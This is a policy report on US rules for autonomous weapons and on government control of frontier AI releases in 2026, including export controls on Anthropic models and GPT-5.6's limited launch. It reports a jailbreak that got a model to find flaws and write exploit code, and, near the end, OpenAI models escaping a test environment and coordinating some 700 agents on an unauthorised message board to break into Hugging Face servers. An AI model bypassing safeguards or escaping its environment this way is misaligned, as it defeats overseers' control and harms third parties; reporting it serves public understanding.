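The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or unguided munitions. It also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which has become important now that software does much of the target-finding.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Basumallik and colleagues quoted Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who took it to mean that people must help decide "how, when, where, and why" the military uses the weapon.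 A commander could meet this standard by studying an area, deciding that the risk to civilians was acceptable and launching a drone that then picked its own targets.

The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it.

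### Neither a ban nor a "human in the loop"

Before the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explained that the directive neither banned such weapons nor required a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. People often describe American policy as having this requirement, but the paper noted that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

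A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe how the military operates, but it does not describe the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human action. Just Security made a similar mistake when it wrote that, on a natural reading, the directive does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. Under the directive, the military may develop and use them if senior officials approve.

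Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research and engineering is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in such weapons. Before a weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

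In the first review, the officials check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal opinion. They must confirm, for example, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to people and things it is not meant to hit. In the second review, they look at test results, operators' training and a full legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can require a new review, so weapons that run on frequently updated AI could need new reviews often.

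Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people;
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
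- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as a jammer that disables a drone's radio link.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The defence policy act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, with an explanation and the waiver's expected length. Basumallik and colleagues noted a gap in this law, which does not require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

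Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. Congress has since required reports on approvals every year through 2029, but these go to its defence committees.

### Ninety days to revise it

Besides the update, Section 3(a) of NSPM-11 requires a review every year, whereas the 2012 and 2023 versions were each valid for up to ten years. Trump did not specify which rules to loosen or tighten. The White House text calls for "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", consistent with the memorandum's four pillars, which could support changes in either direction. An official could argue for a shorter senior review by calling the present one an "unnecessary barrier" to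 adoption, or for keeping it by citing the requirement that AI systems be reliable and controllable.

Horowitz, who had led the 2023 revision, was fairly relaxed about the order. He told Freedberg that the Pentagon had already announced an update and that policy should adapt as technology changes. Shanahan, the retired general, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes, such as updating passages on AI written shortly after ChatGPT's release. He doubted the Pentagon could do a sweeping overhaul properly in that time, and warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

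Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, was more worried. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to weapons killing American troops or civilians in allied countries. A host government might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy could gain a great deal by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and how it would prevent friendly fire, including from "targeting recommendations" made by AI. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) made the letter public.

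Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology might be outdated within six months. That is a good reason to review the directive every year, but it does not justify rushing the first revision.

### Amending the definitions

Just Security argued on July 24 that the directive needed better definitions rather than an overhaul. It first called on the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". For example, a brigade might send a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

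If the scattered tanks are still the group the commander selected, the swarm is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. But if the drones are attacking any tank they find in the area, they are choosing their own targets, and a weapon intended for such use needs the senior review. The article also raised the question of who would be responsible if the swarm broke the laws of war after the original group had dispersed.

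Its second proposal was to clarify how the definitions apply to AI agents that sort intelligence and suggest plans to commanders. The article did not say which category such agents belong in.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* called for a bigger change. It argued that the Pentagon applies the directive mainly to drones and missiles, although the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that directs them. Ukraine coordinates about 400 types of drone through a battlefield system called Delta, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of that war. The Pentagon's nearest equivalent to Delta is the Maven Smart System, which it made a formal programme in March 2026. CSIS proposed defining an autonomous weapon as "any agent", in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

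This follows the logic of the existing definition, which depends on what a system does, not on whether it flies or explodes. But the word "capable" would extend that definition. Just Security gave the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Under the current directive, the Altius can qualify as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only that way. Under the CSIS definition, it would be autonomous however the military used it.

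CSIS was inconsistent about how urgent the change is. It wrote that nobody had yet fielded a drone with complete autonomy and that Russia's V2U had come closest, but later described Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The case for covering the software does not depend on the V2U, because a system like Maven can influence thousands of strikes even if each drone or missile follows human orders.

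### A strike approved in eight seconds

Suppose a targeting program combines drone video, intercepted calls and old intelligence files, and recommends bombing a building. An officer sees the building on a map beside a confidence score and approves the strike eight seconds later.

Under the 2023 directive, this is at most a semi-autonomous system, because the officer selected the target and the definition expressly allows software to suggest targets to an operator. It therefore needs no senior review. If the Pentagon treats the program as a planning tool separate from the aircraft that drops the bomb, the directive does not apply to it. If the program does count as part of the weapon, its screen must help the operator make "informed and appropriate decisions", but the directive sets no minimum time for the decision and does not list the facts the officer must see.

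Just Security's proposed clarification of target groups would not change this case, since one building is an individual target. Its proposal on AI agents would help, because it would require the Pentagon to decide whether the program is part of a weapon system. If it is, the existing rules on testing and screen design would apply.

It is unclear whether the CSIS definition covers the targeting program. An officer has to approve each attack, so the program does not attack without further human intervention. But if someone could turn off the approval step in the settings, the program might be "capable" of attacking without it and would need the senior review. CSIS also wrote that its approach would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would certainly include the targeting program, but it might also include software that ranks intelligence reports or schedules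 refuelling aircraft. The Pentagon would need a narrower test to keep much of its software from requiring review by three of its most senior officials.

CSIS handles this case better because it starts where the important choice is made, but neither proposal deals with the eight seconds. An officer can notice in that time that a building is next to a hospital marked on the map, but cannot find out whether the intelligence file is five years old. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled a military facility in reportedly outdated data. NOTUS reported that Claude had helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, but not that AI had recommended the school. The attacks averaged one every 86 seconds, though many teams can work at once. A useful rule would specify what the officer must be able to check before approving, starting with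 the age and source of the data.

### Congress writes its own rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee came closer to such a rule in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill, which it finished on June 10. The draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and to give operators enough information to monitor them. In the case of the building, investigators could at least find out what the program had used and what the officer had seen. The draft would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, but it does not define that standard, so a review of eight seconds might still meet it.

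The draft would write the senior review into law, so Hegseth could not remove it by revising the directive. It would create a database of failures and near misses, and require ways for people to intervene or take manual control. It would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which goes further than Congress's existing declaration. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would prohibit. But the committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

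Liang reported that most of this language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. Several other senators had offered their own versions, including Adam Schiff with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The draft has two practical weaknesses. It gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. It also does not address the existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still bypass the review.

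The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It allows a year, rather than 90 days, to update the directive, but it requires procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and there was no sign that they had done so. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed the House's own bill, H.R. 8800, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's mid-November summary, *Defense, 2027*, cited the Senate's separate bill, S. 4784. Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, so the Senate's rules could still become law, though perhaps in a weaker form.

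### A new manager and a new command

While the directive remained unchanged, Hegseth reorganised the people who buy and use autonomous weapons. At the start of July he ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). The Pentagon already had a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set up in late 2025 with $225 million, for which it requested about $54 billion for 2027.

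In April, Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would have been part of an existing command. On September 30, in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, he instead announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. A four-star officer would lead the new command, which would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army or Navy has to equip and train forces.

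Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly, rather than for any one type of drone. He wanted to link buying weapons more closely to fighting, so that troops and engineers could improve them between battles. A temporary team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing the command. West is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and Strasiser is a Navy SEAL senior chief (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks after the speech, Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each armed service would also set up a component of the command.

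West and Strasiser set the next deadlines in a one-page memo dated November 30, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained. They planned to:

- send instructions to the joint force and tell the services to create robotics careers by December 4;
- consult Congress on the command's legal powers by December 31;
- send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027;
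- have the command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027.

The command needs legislation, and the Senate's defence bill may provide some of it. Liang wrote that the draft would require a similar robotics command, but the Senate Armed Services Committee said in its summary that the bill would permit one. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably assemble a smaller organisation that way, but he cannot delegate powers the law has not given him.

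The new command would be subject to Directive 3000.09, which covers every combatant command. But the directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing, testing and submitting weapons for review. A command that develops its own weapons would need the same duties, so the Pentagon has a practical reason to finish the update before October 2027. The head of the command would also be under pressure to field drones quickly, and would need the same senior officials to approve any weapon meant to choose its own targets.

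## Export controls on Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6, June and July

The order Trump signed on June 2 included a clause disclaiming any mandatory licence for new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down for everyone. Public access to one of them, Claude Fable 5, resumed on July 1. In the meantime, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies at the government's request. The voluntary framework that might have handled both cases did not exist yet.

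### The jailbreak report and the June 12 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos 5. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with filters meant to stop it from helping hackers.

Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

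The two sides disagree about much of what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and imposed the controls only as "a last resort". A source close to Anthropic said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

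The administration gave several reasons for the letter, and they call for different remedies. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The official who spoke to Axios cited the jailbreak, but also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. A better filter on Fable would deal with the jailbreak, but it would not secure the government's own networks or remove an intruder from Mythos.

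The severity of the jailbreak is also disputed. Officials told Fox Business that it opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denied this and said that eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Commerce released no evidence for the officials' claim at the time. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter that weekend.

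### How an export control reached users in the United States

An export control normally stops a product from leaving the country. This one also applied inside the United States, because American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export" to that person's own country. Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties.

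Under the letter, Anthropic would need a licence for Fable to repair a program for a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa, but not for an American at the next desk. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published that evening, said the company therefore had to disable both models for all customers. Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but that result was predictable.

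Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to American firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters deal with specific buyers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

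Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two sources of authority that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for shutting out a user in Canada.

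It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet exports anything. A customer sends text to a server and gets text back, but never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown saw the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

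Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates the government's best answer, which is that a foreign laboratory could distill Fable from its output, so access amounts to a transfer of the technology. The essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. Distillation is a real danger, and in June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude this way, according to *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a post by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. That danger is a reason to change the rules, but it does not show that they already cover remote access. The letter's legal basis was probably strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly and weakest for ordinary customers.

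Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned Lutnick's authority in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later.

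### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in Washington on June 15, and access returned in two stages. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter of June 26 that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations or to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mowshowitz reported that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access. Mythos, the less restricted model, returned while Fable stayed offline, which made sense if the aim was to equip vetted defenders before the public.

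On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the Amazon technique had got only requests within that margin past them. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Commerce's Center for AI Standards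 and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the decision to pull the model.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with company staff on hand during the tests;
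- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on malicious use before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws created by the June 2 order;
- to set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing;
- to help write a voluntary security standard for all developers of advanced models.

It is unclear how much of this was a condition of Fable's return. The law firm Steptoe wrote that the return "has conditions". Lutnick's June 26 letter said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. But Anthropic described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had been cooperating with officials on testing for nearly two years. Lutnick's public statement of June 30, as Fox Business quoted it, set no conditions.

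The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued about the technique's scores on June 12, which would have been more useful than arguing about whether the company was taking the matter seriously.

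### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials about it in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

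Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24 Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber".

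OpenAI started the limited release on June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter restoring Mythos. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, named after the strongest of the three versions, that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Altman was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI told them it proposed names and the government gave feedback.

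OpenAI judged Sol less dangerous than the government's caution implied. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. Sol therefore stayed below the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company still supported a phased release, because no benchmark can capture every way people might combine a model with other tools.

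OpenAI objected to letting the government choose the first users. It wrote that this should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The company had accepted the arrangement as a short-term step and the quickest way to a wide release, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". The strongest part of its objection is the point about defenders, because a list of 20 companies leaves out nearly all the hospitals, utilities and volunteer programmers the June 2 order was supposed to help.

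CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission to proceed. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary. On July 9, 13 days after the limited launch, OpenAI released all three versions to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

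### The argument that this was licensing in practice

Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States now had a licensing system for AI models in all but name. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the case in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by its technology policy chief, Adam Conner. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to the right, had argued the same from the day Trump signed the order. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

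1. On paper, a developer may release a new model without the government's permission.
2. Commerce nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that officials thought unsafe.
3. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its own model at the government's request, let officials clear the first customers, and waited for their agreement before releasing it widely.
4. Any developer with a model of similar ability must expect the same treatment if it goes ahead without the government's agreement.
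5. A company that cannot safely sell a product until officials agree needs a licence, whatever the government calls it.

Conner mainly emphasized the link between the second and third steps. No single step creates a licensing system, he wrote, but the use of export controls against Anthropic was an "implicit threat" to every later developer, so OpenAI's consent was voluntary "in name only". He also worried about who holds the power, and gave a hypothetical in which officials secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. He acknowledged that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate".

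In *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that a model as capable as Mythos affects state sovereignty, so no government will leave its release to a private company. He thought Anthropic had been naive to rely on the order's text, given its quarrels with the administration. In his view, every frontier developer now needed "an explicit green light", and he wrote that he could not pretend to be angry about that. But he objected that Anthropic got only a letter on a Friday evening, whereas a drug company turned down by the Food and Drug Administration gets written reasons and a right of appeal.

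Ten days later, after the news about GPT-5.6, he added in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. According to Mowshowitz, he also said that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode, though the centre did eventually test both companies' models.

### How well the premises hold up

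Nobody disputes the first premise, and the White House relied on it in July when it denied giving OpenAI permission. The second is also a matter of record. But Commerce's action against Fable was closer to a product recall than to a launch licence, since the model had already been on sale for three days and a new report about it prompted the letter. The magazine Transformer criticised the government on this point in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, calling the result a "post-hoc system" and the worst version of licensing.

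It is unclear whether Anthropic released Fable without the government's agreement. A person close to the company told Reuters that it had tested Fable with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it. Sources told Fox Business only that officials had described the release as the first test case for the June order. If the person close to Anthropic was right, the episode shows that government approval gave the company little security, rather than that Anthropic was penalized for releasing the model without it.

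OpenAI's conduct supports the third premise in nearly every detail. It also fits the ordinary idea of a licence better than the Anthropic case does, because officials acted before the launch. The administration replies that OpenAI agreed to the request. OpenAI also described its case as voluntary, and it had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. Conner called it "certain" that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to its rival. That is very likely, but the public evidence is mostly the timing. No one has produced evidence of a threat to OpenAI, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused.

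The fourth premise rests on only two cases. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the second case as the answer to whether the government was singling Anthropic out. That case weakens the theory that it was, and a White House official had already said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company's dispute with the Pentagon was "completely unrelated". The remark to Axios about "models of that caliber" suggests a general practice for the most capable models. The practice did not extend to less capable ones. At the end of June, while Fable was still offline, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model roughly as capable as Opus 4.8.

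Defenders of the administration can also point out that the export controls rest on a separate law, which the order's disclaimer does not cover. This is a good answer to the charge that Trump defied his own order, but it does not help a developer who needs to know whether the government can stop a release, under whatever statute. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick's letter literally required a licence. A more promising reply is that export control law may not cover remote access to a model. If a court agreed, Commerce would lose its most visible means of pressure, and companies could refuse the next request with less to fear.

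The restrictions were also short, at 19 and 13 days. A new medicine can spend years in review, and the speed here suggests that officials wanted the models on the market, although the quick approvals still amounted to licensing. Ball also thought the delays were expensive. He argued, in a passage reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, Fable lost about a sixth of it.

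The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Conner's. By July the government had shown that it could take a leading model off the market and get another developer to wait, and Lutnick himself had used the word "approve". But the government had not shown that every new model needed its consent, or that it had a legal right to require it. The complaint about missing rules is the best supported, because neither Lutnick's letters nor the White House's statements gave a test that a developer could apply to its own model in advance.

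Conner and Ball both wanted Congress to supply one. Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override it. Ball would build on state laws and the companies' own safety policies, with private auditors checking compliance and the government supervising the auditors. Anthropic took a similar position even on the night it lost Fable, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute.

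## The unpublished framework for testing models, August to December

The voluntary framework that might have handled the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases was ready about a month after those cases ended. On August 3 a White House official said the administration had completed it by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was now talking to "many more" companies.

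White House staff went through the document with industry the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies as attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Nobody has published a list of participants. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the briefing, which is hard to reconcile with the longer list of attendees unless staff held several meetings, as Axios reported.

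Accounts also differ on whether the text was final. Forlini said the companies were reviewing a "current draft", while an official told CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Most likely the text was complete and the two sides were still working out how to use it, since the official who spoke to Axios mentioned discussions about "next steps".

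### Closed models with the newest abilities

Almost everything the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials briefed, most of whom spoke anonymously. They told Axios that the framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so customers can use the model but cannot download it. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release.

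A participating developer gives officials its model for up to 30 days. The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices review the model, with no single agency in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", but it did not specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a large concession because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work. The rule may only cover government staff. The June order requires protection against insider misuse when officials receive a model, and the access logs would serve the same purpose.

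Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine something close to what customers will get, safeguards included. But the review comes too late for dangers that appear while the developer is still testing. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 of them joined the attack. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, recounts these findings. At least one of the models was unreleased, and OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour back to early May, so a check in the last month before release would not have prevented the break-in.

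### A different test from the one in the order

Under the June order, a covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The framework's reported definition seems wider in one respect, because "national security risks" could include help with making a biological weapon, which the order's test leaves out. Officials would not need new legal powers to ask about such dangers, because developers take part voluntarily.

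In other respects the definition is narrower than the order's. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and its threshold is absolute, while "state-of-the-art" depends on what other models can do. Suppose the best model today passes the order's cyber threshold, and a smaller company produces an equally capable one a year from now. The second model would also pass and be just as useful to a hacker, but it would probably fall outside the framework because the leading models would have improved by then. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

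It is unclear how the two definitions fit together. An agency framework cannot change the president's order, under which the director of the NSA decides which models to designate. The framework's conditions may apply in addition to the classified threshold, with "national security risks" as a loose description of hacking ability. In that case the framework covers fewer models than the order would allow. If officials mean to examine biological and other risks as well, they have gone beyond the order's subject. The sources said the framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so even companies that have read it may not know which reading is right.

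### The exclusion of open models

The exclusion is easiest to defend for open models already in circulation, since no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But that is also a reason to test open models before release. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model if a problem appears later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but cannot do the same for downloaded copies of an open model. Testing open models early would give officials more information while they could still act on it.

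American companies that publish their weights disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Some people told Nolan that it would spare companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Others feared that customers would prefer closed products they saw as "government-approved". Some of these companies did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek Washington's approval. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be "the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese models. He called the framework a way to cooperate before release and said the dispute over Americans' use of Chinese models was a separate matter.

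The administration had considered several ways to handle that dispute. It could allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department could put the developers on its Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. The NSA and the National Cyber Director could advise against using the models. As of early August, officials had not chosen an approach.

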